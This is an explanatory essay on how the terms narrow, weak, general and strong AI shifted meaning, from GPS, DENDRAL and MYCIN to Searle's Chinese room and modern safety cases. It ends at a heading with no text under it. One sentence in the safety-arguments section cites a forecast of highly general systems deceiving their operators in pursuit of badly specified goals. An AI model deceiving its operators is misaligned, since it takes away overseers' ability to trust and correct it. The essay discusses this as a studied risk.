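# Narrow AI, weak AI and general intelligence: how the terms changed meaning and how that affected arguments about AI risk

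## What the terms can mean, and why safety arguments depend on them

"Narrow AI" usually means a computer system that performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Its usual opposite is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, on most definitions at about human level or above. The older terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" referred to claims about computers and the mind. The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains human thinking, and "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

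Many writers now treat the two pairs as one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (2019) gives "Narrow AI" as another name for weak AI and "Strong AI" as another name for AGI. Aalto University's introductory course page *Defining Artificial Intelligence* keeps the pairs apart but warns that people loosely use them as synonyms. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* suggests that people do this because they usually assume general intelligence either requires consciousness or produces it.

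People use the same terms to argue about whether AI systems can cause serious harm, and companies and governments use them in rules for those systems. An argument that changes the meaning of "weak" partway through can be invalid even if it sounds right.

### Five questions

People have used "narrow", "weak", "general" and "strong" to answer at least five different questions about a system.

1. Does it have a mind? That is, does it understand anything or have experiences, or does it only behave like something that does?
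2. How broad are its abilities? Breadth is how many different kinds of task the system can do or learn.
3. How well does it perform? Level is how good the system is at a given task, usually compared with people.
4. How autonomously does it act? Autonomy is how far it pursues goals over many steps without human direction.
5. What did its makers build it for? Purpose is the use they had in view, which may be smaller or larger than what the system turns out to do.

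Breadth and level are easy to confuse. In languages, for example, breadth is how many a person speaks and level is how well they speak them. But a measure of breadth depends on the level required. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" scheme, defines breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Lowering that target therefore makes the same system count as broader.

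How many tasks a system can do also depends on what counts as a separate task. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) classes a system that does many different jobs within structural biology as general-purpose. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow because they see it as doing a single task. They leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and compare machines with people too loosely.

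Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from 0 to 5 on a scale they adapt from one for driverless cars. But a system can work alone for a long time on a task that someone else chose. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can finish by itself, based on how long a human expert would need. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that this captures only directed autonomy, meaning what a system accomplishes once somebody has told it to start. A model could score very high on METR's measure without ever starting anything on its own initiative.

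The same kind of product can be classified differently depending on whether it is judged by purpose or by breadth, most visibly in the case of language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) classes language models as domain-specific because their makers optimise them to imitate text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 3 out of 5 for generality, based on what users get from it (translation, advice, finding information).

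The phrase "general-purpose AI" can also cause confusion because it refers to breadth and does not imply human-level ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes it from AGI and says that several systems already qualify as general-purpose AI. The interim report of 2024 calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI. "Weaker" here means easier to satisfy, another sense of the word that is unrelated to minds.

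### Four systems compared

The table below answers the five questions for four machines. The entries are rough, and the mind column records a dispute.

| System | Mind (disputed) | Breadth | Level | Autonomy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Disputed in theory, though hardly anyone says yes | A few operations on numbers | Far above any person at arithmetic | None: it responds to each key press | Arithmetic |
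| Chess program such as Stockfish | Disputed in theory, though hardly anyone says yes | One game | Above every human player | Picks its own moves; a person starts and ends the game | Playing and analysing chess |
| Early language model (ChatGPT-3.5) | Disputed | Many kinds of language task | Uneven: decent short essays, unreliable mathematics | Low: it answers when prompted and takes no action online | Conversation and text of any kind |
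| 2026 agent model | Disputed | Very wide, including software and the use of other programs | Uneven, but expert or better on many tasks | High once instructed: it plans and carries out long tasks | Open-ended work on a user's behalf |

Calculators fit awkwardly on a single scale. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at their lowest level, "No AI", although no human can match it at arithmetic. That level is based on what kind of thing a calculator is, not on how well it calculates.

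"Agent", in the last row, is no better defined than "narrow". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition. It notes that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Both descriptions concern autonomy and neither requires breadth, so an agent that only books flights would satisfy them.

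Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for ChatGPT-3.5 and a driverless Waymo car show how freely the answers vary. Their ratings include what they call efficacy, the effect that a system can have on its surroundings. The car gets 4 out of 5 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, while the chatbot gets 2 for each. But the chatbot scores higher for generality, with 3 against the car's 2, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

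In practice, breadth, skill and autonomy tend to go together. Morris and colleagues argue that more capable systems "unlock" more autonomous ways of using them, so a broad and skilled model is more likely to end up working unsupervised. They add that designers still choose how much autonomy to grant. The correlation can weaken or disappear because it depends on how people build and use AI, not on what the terms mean.

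On the evidence so far, the mind column is independent of the others. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person gives perfect answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. If Searle is right, a machine could match people at every task without having a mind. Someone who thinks Searle is wrong still has to find out separately what a given machine can do. Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities and leave out consciousness, partly because scientists have no agreed test for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency similarly, arguing that a robot may cross a room and do complicated things there without holding beliefs that resemble a person's.

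### Safety arguments and thresholds

A safety argument starts from premises about a system and ends in a conclusion about harm. Engineers have a formal version, the safety case, which Britain's nuclear industry introduced in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the most advanced AI models. It describes a safety case as having objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The developer has to persuade a reader who starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

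In their worked sketch of such an argument, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The sketch uses an "inability argument", meaning an argument that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts list dangerous abilities, and testers then supply evidence that the model lacks each one. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is sufficient.

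The sketch depends on how well the model performs particular tasks in a particular setting, not on whether the model has a mind. Total breadth hardly matters either, since a system with only three abilities fails if one of them is on the list. The sketch allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and added tools, after which the developer must write a new case. A description such as "narrow" can also go out of date when someone connects a model to new software.

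A threshold is a limit set in advance that triggers a duty when a system crosses it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as giving real help to a person building a biological weapon. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and compute is a crude proxy for danger, though useful as a first filter. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), leading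 developers tie stronger controls to capabilities and regulators have used training compute as a proxy, which roughly fits that division.

A threshold works only if the people it binds can tell when a system has crossed it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so. If a rule imposed a duty once a company built "AGI", two parties to the rule could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the duty had begun.

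Labels also determine what a document covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits itself to general-purpose AI and puts "narrow systems such as self-driving cars" out of scope. A reader who already associates "narrow" with "harmless" could easily mistake this decision about where to direct research for a judgment that the cars are safe.

### An argument that changes its subject

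The problem is arguing that an AI system is weak because it does not really understand, narrow because it is weak, and not dangerous because it is narrow.

The opening clause is about mind, and we can accept it for the sake of argument. "So it is weak" departs from Searle's usage, because he used "weak AI" for a view that researchers hold about computers, and here "weak" describes a machine. The change does little harm as long as "weak" means only "without a mind". In ordinary English, however, "weak" also means feeble, so the word suggests a low level of ability, for which nobody has offered evidence.

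"So it is narrow" moves from a claim about mind to a claim about breadth. Someone can deny that ChatGPT-3.5 understands anything and still watch it translate a letter and then write code. The conclusion follows only with the added premise that a system without understanding cannot do many kinds of task. Some people believe something like this, and it is one half of the assumption that IBM describes. But it is a substantive claim about minds and abilities that needs its own support, and anyone who treats "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms assumes it without argument.

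Concluding "so it is not dangerous" from a system's narrowness ignores its level, autonomy, purpose and effect on its surroundings. The Waymo car is narrow, but it drives at speed among pedestrians, so its mistakes can injure people. Buhl and colleagues mention biological design tools as specialised systems that may deserve their own safety cases. The 2025 international report likewise calls narrow AI potentially "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

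Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly at the highest levels of general ability. They think the danger from narrow systems comes more from what people do with them. A chess engine won't plot against its owner, because it has none of the abilities that plotting requires. Calling a system "narrow" is a fair way to say that it lacks those abilities, provided that someone has checked.

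Similar reasoning can also lead to alarm. It goes from the claim that a system is general to the claim that it is strong, then that it has a mind and wishes of its own, and finally that it will turn against people. This argument fails at the same steps as the reassuring one.

Real texts are seldom as crude as either. Rehak reports that people sometimes call narrow AI "weak" and AGI "strong", describes AGI as having consciousness and emotions, places every existing system in the narrow class, and concludes that human extinction by a superintelligence is not to be expected. This resembles the model argument, except that Rehak never calls narrow systems harmless and lists surveillance, fraud, military use and unjust welfare decisions among their dangers. Part of the case against calling language models general-purpose also concerns their level of capability, since it rests on chatbots that gave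 useless or harmful answers. The premise about mind supports a different claim, that present systems lack agency, because Rehak holds that agency involves intention and conscious decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would not accept that step, since they define agency without human-like mental states.

Finding that a text merges the terms therefore proves little about its reasoning. To test whether the merging changed what people concluded about AI risk or only how they worded it, one can take an argument or rule, replace each "weak", "narrow" or "general" with what it meant there, and check whether the argument's conclusion still follows or the rule's threshold still covers the same systems.

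## 1955 to 1987: general problem solvers and expert systems

In the first decades of artificial intelligence research, "weak" often described general methods, which are procedures that a program can use to solve many kinds of problem. Researchers called these methods weak because they tended to be slow or to fail once a problem grew large. The powerful programs were specialised. Later writers who use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI apply "weak" to specialised systems instead.

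Most of the earliest programs did one thing each. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), written by a founder of the field who took part in much of that history, lists theorem-proving, chess, checkers, symbolic integration and the balancing of assembly lines among the typical tasks. Researchers picked a hard, well-defined problem and showed that a machine could solve it. By 1965 they had noticed that the main programs shared a technique, which became known as heuristic search. Such a program treats a problem as a branching set of possible steps and uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which steps to try. A heuristic may lead to the solution but doesn't guarantee it.

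### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw tried to build one program that could search for solutions in any subject. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986) dates their first proposal of this program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to 1957. They described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958).

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. A person gave it a starting point, a goal, a set of allowed moves, and a table showing which moves reduce which kinds of difference. The program compared the starting point with the goal, picked a difference and looked up a move that would reduce it. If GPS couldn't yet apply the move, it set itself the subgoal of making the move possible, and treated that subgoal the same way as the original problem.

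The teaching page *General Problem Solver* reproduces a run of GPS on a small logic problem. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed set of rules for rewriting logical expressions.

1. R is on the left in the first expression and on the right in the second. GPS applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and", which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
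2. The right-hand sides now match. The left-hand sides differ because one is an "if-then" statement and the other an "or" statement. GPS picks a rule that doesn't fit an "if-then" statement, considers the subgoal of making it fit, rates that subgoal as no easier than the one it is already working on, and drops it.
3. GPS picks another rule, which rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". The whole expression is now "(P or Q) and R".
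4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS applies the swapping rule again, finds that the two expressions are identical, and stops.

The run takes 16 goals and subgoals for a problem that a student of logic would solve in a few lines. The procedure itself contains nothing about logic, so the same program can work on a different kind of problem if it is given different objects, moves and differences. George Ernst and Newell tested how general the program was and reported in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) that it handled eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the river-crossing puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and completing letter series.

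GPS handled eleven tasks, many more than a chess program, but the tasks had much in common. Each had an exact starting position, an exact goal and a fixed list of moves, and people had to translate each one into the form that GPS accepted. McCarthy thought GPS failed as a truly general problem solver because most problems don't come in the form of one expression to be turned into another, and rules for transforming expressions can't easily capture most of the knowledge that people use to solve them. He still credited GPS with being the first system to separate the methods for handling goals and subgoals from the subject that it worked on.

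### Power against generality

By the late 1960s, researchers had begun to describe the trade-off between generality and power as something like a law. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg quote two versions of it in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971). In 1968 Edward Feigenbaum wrote of a kind of "law of nature" by which a problem solver's power falls as its generality rises, and grows with the information it has about the specific task. In 1969 Newell described "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". He explained that a method can exploit every extra condition in the statement of a problem.

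Combination locks are a simple example. Trying every combination will open any lock, given enough time. Someone who knows that a lock's owner always uses a family birthday can open that owner's locks quickly, but this knowledge doesn't help with anyone else's. The second method is more powerful because it relies on a fact that holds for only a few locks.

Newell called general but inefficient methods "weak methods". They include generate-and-test (produce candidate answers and check each one), hill climbing (keep taking the step that brings the most improvement) and heuristic search. They are weak because they assume little about the problem, so "weak" here doesn't mean narrow. The term also has nothing to do with minds, unlike Searle's "weak AI".

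Feigenbaum and colleagues also distinguished breadth from level, almost as people do today. They called breadth "generality" and level "expertness", and counted reasonable cost as part of expertness. They added that experts are usually specialists.

The inverse relationship holds between individual methods, and a system can contain many methods, so a broad system need not perform badly. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe one such proposal, the "big switch hypothesis", in which a general problem solver is a collection of specialists with a switch that selects the right one for each problem. Its supporters pointed to people, who are weak and shallow reasoners outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. So even in 1971 the trade-off was compatible with a machine that was both broad and highly skilled, and whether today's general models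 beat specialised ones has to be tested.

### DENDRAL

Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had reached these views by building DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. Its main input came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with an electron beam and records how many fragments there are of each mass. DENDRAL returned a ranked list of structures that could have produced those fragments.

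The core of the program was a generate-and-test pair. The Structure Generator listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms in a formula. The Predictor then calculated the spectrum each arrangement should produce and compared it with the real one. Both parts could handle any molecule in the program's domain, mostly molecules without rings. On larger problems the pair failed because, as the three put it, "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive".

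They first tried calling the Predictor to check each partial structure as the Generator built it. This failed because the Predictor was too slow to call so often, and because its theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the Generator built outwards from the centre.

The solution was to give the program specialised rules for finding clues in the spectrum before the search began. Ketones, for example, have a carbon-oxygen group between two chains of carbon atoms. A ketone tends to break on either side of that group, which has a mass of 28. The two resulting fragments both include the group, so their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. The rule for ketones looks for two peaks that fit this sum and meet some conditions on height. For the ketone 3-nonanone, such rules cut 1,936 plausible structures to seven, and the program ranked the correct one first.

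The effect was larger for amines, which contain nitrogen. The formula of the largest amine in the tests allowed 14,715,813 structures. Rules for the mass spectrum reduced these to 1,284,792, and using a second instrument's count of one type of carbon group left only one. Amine problems took about half a second on average. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that on such problems the specialised methods could be 30,000 times as fast as the most general ones in the program.

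DENDRAL matched the best human experts on some families of molecules, but its developers rated it as a novice or worse on the rest, "most of chemistry". It was therefore both narrow and uneven, and its speed depended on its narrowness.

But DENDRAL's developers still pursued generality. When the program had no specialised rules for a molecule, it fell back on its general methods. The developers also wrote a program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to derive rules for new families of molecules, which had previously required long sessions with a chemist. Feigenbaum later called the 1971 paper the first publication of the generalisation that "knowledge is power".

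### McCarthy on general artificial intelligence

Newell's history dates the dispute over "power versus generality" to 1965–1975. In that account, "power" stood for the early programs, each of which did one difficult thing. Critics objected that none could do the supposedly trivial things that people call common sense. Researchers responded by trying to understand everyday reasoning through small artificial puzzles, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas. By about 1975 they had returned to large practical problems, and the new programs got their power more from specialised knowledge than from search. Newell warns that the dates are very approximate and admits he took sides in some of the disputes.

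John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had argued for generality since the late 1950s. In 1971 McCarthy won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and chose generality as the topic of the award lecture. An August draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), contrasts programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, with "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human".

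This is close to many later definitions of AGI, decades before that term became common. It combines breadth (any problem) with level (whatever a human can do). It doesn't require consciousness, and in the draft McCarthy praises the mathematician Alan Turing for separating the technical problem of AI from "quasi-theological philosophical considerations". McCarthy was asking for general AI nine years before Searle wrote about "strong AI".

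McCarthy never published the 1971 lecture, and explained in 1986 that the topic had turned out to be too ambitious. In the replacement text, he called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". Programmers often had to rewrite a whole program to add a small idea. Nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense facts that any program could consult, such as what happens when a robot moves an object or how buying and selling work. McCarthy thought the key obstacle was the lack of a language for expressing such facts.

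One difficulty was that common-sense rules have endless exceptions. "Birds can fly" is false of penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet set in concrete. Researchers had by then developed logics that let a program assume a bird flies unless it has information to the contrary. McCarthy thought these logics helped a good deal but still did not produce the general database.

### MYCIN

Meanwhile, the specialised approach had produced programs called expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that "expert" was meant to suggest both narrow specialisation and competence, and that systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. The best-known example was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Buchanan and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis.

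MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, which *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) calls production rules. Under one rule, if an organism took up a certain laboratory stain (was "gram-positive"), was round and grew in chains, there was "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.7, that it was a streptococcus.

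MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it searched for rules whose conclusions named one, then checked whether the conditions of those rules were met. If another rule could settle a condition, MYCIN worked through that rule next; otherwise it prompted the doctor for the information. Its questions were therefore relevant to the goal it was working on at that moment. A doctor could also ask the reason for a question, and the program would display the rule it was using.

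The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between -1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN added part of the second factor to the first, in proportion to the doubt that remained. If one rule supports streptococcus with 0.7 and another with 0.4, the combined certainty is 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.82. Further support brings the total closer to 1 but never above it. The developers used these factors, which were not probabilities, as a practical way to record how strongly experts felt that one fact pointed to another.

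MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a 1984 book on the project, gives the conditions for using this kind of program. The problem should be narrow enough for people to assemble the knowledge in a reasonable time, and it should belong to a "closed world" with a limited vocabulary. MYCIN's developers treated narrowness as a design requirement and relied on it to get good performance.

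### The blinded evaluation

An earlier study of MYCIN's advice had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) did not tell the judges which advice was MYCIN's. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, selecting them to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior doctor (the "resident") and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription for each case.

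Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on meningitis then rated the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They classed each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. That made 80 ratings per prescriber. The last column below shows the number of cases in which a prescription would have missed a treatable infection.

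| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges | Treatable infections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

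MYCIN had the highest approval rate, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, this result suggests that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists, but does not show that it was better than all of them. The judges also disagreed widely with each other, which helps explain why even the top score was only 65%. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had chosen the same treatment, and the other four wanted to add a second drug.

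The faculty specialists set a demanding standard, since three of them would have qualified as judges. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance partly to its detailed knowledge of meningitis and partly to its thoroughness, because it did not omit rare diseases once someone had entered them. The program routinely checked for clues such as the patient's week of headaches, a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis.

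The study measured how well MYCIN performed on one task, under conditions that suited the program. A person had already examined the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down. The developers had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its infectious disease knowledge in 1978. The evaluation therefore couldn't show what would happen when a busy doctor used MYCIN on a patient whose illness was outside its range.

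### The cholera example

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, describes what happens if a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first.

Cholera kills by making the body lose fluid, and the loss continues while the antibiotic is working, so a doctor has to replace the fluid straight away. MYCIN couldn't represent two processes going on at the same time, as McCarthy points out in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture. It couldn't represent change over time at all, and it didn't predict what a treatment would do to a patient. Its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites and antibiotics, but not to illness or death.

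This is an early safety argument in which the danger comes from narrowness. It needs three premises: the program lacks knowledge that matters in the case at hand, it offers the same kind of recommendation as it would for meningitis with no sign that anything is missing, and someone acts on the advice without supplying what the program left out. The argument doesn't require MYCIN to have goals of its own, to be able to act without a doctor, or to perform poorly at its proper task. A record of good advice on meningitis could even make matters worse by giving doctors a reason to trust the program on cholera.

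The third premise is the doubtful one, as McCarthy acknowledged. A physician would presumably know that the patient needs fluids and would look elsewhere for how to provide them. Experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether doctors could safely use the program on their own computers. Some thought they could, as long as somebody kept it up to date with new tests and drugs. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

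McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* records an audience member's suggestion that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties to a consultation (the program, the physician and the patient) have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it when using MYCIN, and that it was unclear whether the program needed it too. An abstract from the previous year, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), states the general rule that until programs have some general common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

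That rule makes the safety of a narrow system depend on the people around it. A chess program can do without common sense because the board contains everything relevant to the game. Medicine has no such boundary, so a doctor has to notice when a case falls outside what the program covers. The cholera example therefore matters more when people supervise a narrow medical program less closely.

### Brittleness

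McCarthy's word for this weakness was "brittle". A brittle program is hard and expensive to extend beyond the scope its designers had in mind, and it usually doesn't recognise its own limitations, which can be dangerous. MYCIN did catch some inputs it couldn't handle. If a doctor typed in the name of a bacterium it had no record of, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". Cholera was a worse case because MYCIN accepted the name and gave advice.

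Bobrow and colleagues identify the same two faults. They note that systems like MYCIN often don't state the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN also associated symptoms with diseases and diseases with drugs, but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A system without such a model has little else to use when a case doesn't match its rules.

Their account of R1 shows how much work it took to extend a system. R1 checked customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts should fit together. The first prototype, tested in 1980, had roughly 750 rules. Turning it into the company's standard tool took more than 50 person-years of further work and brought the total to about 3,500 rules. About 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of computer. The system was a clear success, handling over 97% of orders for one major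 product line. R1's mistakes usually just delayed a delivery, so its narrowness was far less dangerous than MYCIN's.

R1 was useful, but Digital nearly cancelled it three times, and Bobrow and colleagues partly blame the label. People at the company expected an "expert system" to be an expert from the start, and lost confidence when the prototype kept making mistakes. Instead of arguing over what counts as an expert, Bobrow and colleagues recommend asking how well a program does on a specific set of tasks and how wide that set is, which are again the questions of level and breadth.

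Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a cure for brittleness in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They kept the main lesson of DENDRAL, that a program needs a great deal of specific knowledge to perform well, and added a "breadth hypothesis". It held that to handle unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat had already begun a project called Cyc to provide such knowledge, with people entering common-sense facts by hand. He and Feigenbaum treated generality as a property of what a program knows, whereas in GPS it had been a property of the methods and had made them less powerful. They expected programs without broad knowledge to keep failing as MYCIN had with cholera.

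## 1980: Searle's strong and weak AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle asked whether a program could understand anything at all. This was a separate question from how much a program should know and how many kinds of problem it should handle, which the builders of GPS, DENDRAL and MYCIN cared about.

### Two views about programs

Weak AI, which Searle also called "cautious" AI, is the view that computers are useful for studying the mind mainly as "a very powerful tool". Researchers can use computers to formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously and precisely. For instance, a psychologist who suspects that people remember a story by fitting it to a familiar pattern can write a program that works this way and check whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

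Strong AI consists of two claims. The first is that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", so a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. The second is that such a program is itself an explanation of human thinking, not just a tool for testing explanations. In that paper, Searle argued only against strong AI and had no objection to weak AI.

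Searle defined strong and weak AI as views about computers rather than kinds of machine. Two psychologists could run the same program on the same computer, one believing in strong AI and the other only in weak AI. Neither definition depends on how many tasks a program can do or how well it does them.

Searle also did not treat the difference as a matter of degree. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he put a computer's understanding at "zero". Programmers can broaden a narrow system by adding one task at a time, but if Searle is right, no number of added tasks would bring a program any closer to having a mind.

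### The restaurant program

Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would answer no if asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

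According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank's programs could respond only to a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant, all in the third person. People had built the programs and their databases by hand, and the sentence or two of output rarely surprised them. The programs were at least as narrow as MYCIN, yet the strong AI claim was that they literally understood the stories.

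Searle noted that Schank was not personally committed to that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schank explained in 1978 that a program "understands" a story if it can build a linked chain of causes representing what took place. A programmer can check for such a chain by inspecting the program's output. By 2015 Schank held that no computer can understand what a person tells it.

Searle's argument did not depend on how Schank's program worked, and the other systems he discussed varied widely in breadth. He criticized Newell and Simon's claim, in a 1963 paper on GPS, that the kind of thinking they attributed to computers was exactly the same as in people. He also criticized McCarthy's remark that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". GPS was far broader than a thermostat, but the claim that a system has a mind can be made about either.

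### The Chinese room

To test the claims of strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job by hand.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room and receives a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. A second batch arrives, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with more English rules that specify which Chinese symbols to hand back in response.
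4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols that Searle hands back answers. Searle knows none of this.
5. The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers in the ordinary way.
6. Eventually Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that the Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's.

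To a reader outside, the answers in the two languages are equally good. But Searle understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do. So running the program can't be enough to produce understanding, whether a person or a computer runs it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes the argument as two premises and a conclusion. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

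This example challenges the first claim of strong AI. Searle was more cautious about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. The example suggests that a program has nothing to do with how people understand stories, but he accepted that it doesn't demonstrate this.

### No limit on behaviour

In the sixth step, Searle assumed that someone had written a program that let the room give perfect answers. He didn't try to show that anyone could write one. The argument needs this assumption because, if the room gave clumsy answers, a supporter of strong AI could blame the program and ask for a better one.

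The Chinese room therefore can't show that a machine without a mind must perform worse than a person. Searle stated that a system can have human abilities in some area without any "intentionality", the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are about things. An adding machine, for example, calculates without thinking about numbers. Searle also imagined a robot that behaved exactly like a human being, and argued that we would stop attributing a mind to it once we learned that it was running a program.

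The stipulation doesn't show that machines can do everything, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse like a person was so far out of reach that it was science fiction. Language models have since made that objection much weaker. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle against other critics, asked whether any system could pass a test of conversation without drawing on abilities to sense and move. If he is right to suspect that none could, a program in a sealed room is limited in what it can do, but the evidence for that limit would have to come from trying to build such a program.

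The Chinese room therefore doesn't support the argument that a computer will fail at a difficult task because it doesn't understand what it is doing. Anyone who makes that argument has to reject Searle's stipulation and hold that good enough performance requires understanding.

### The systems reply

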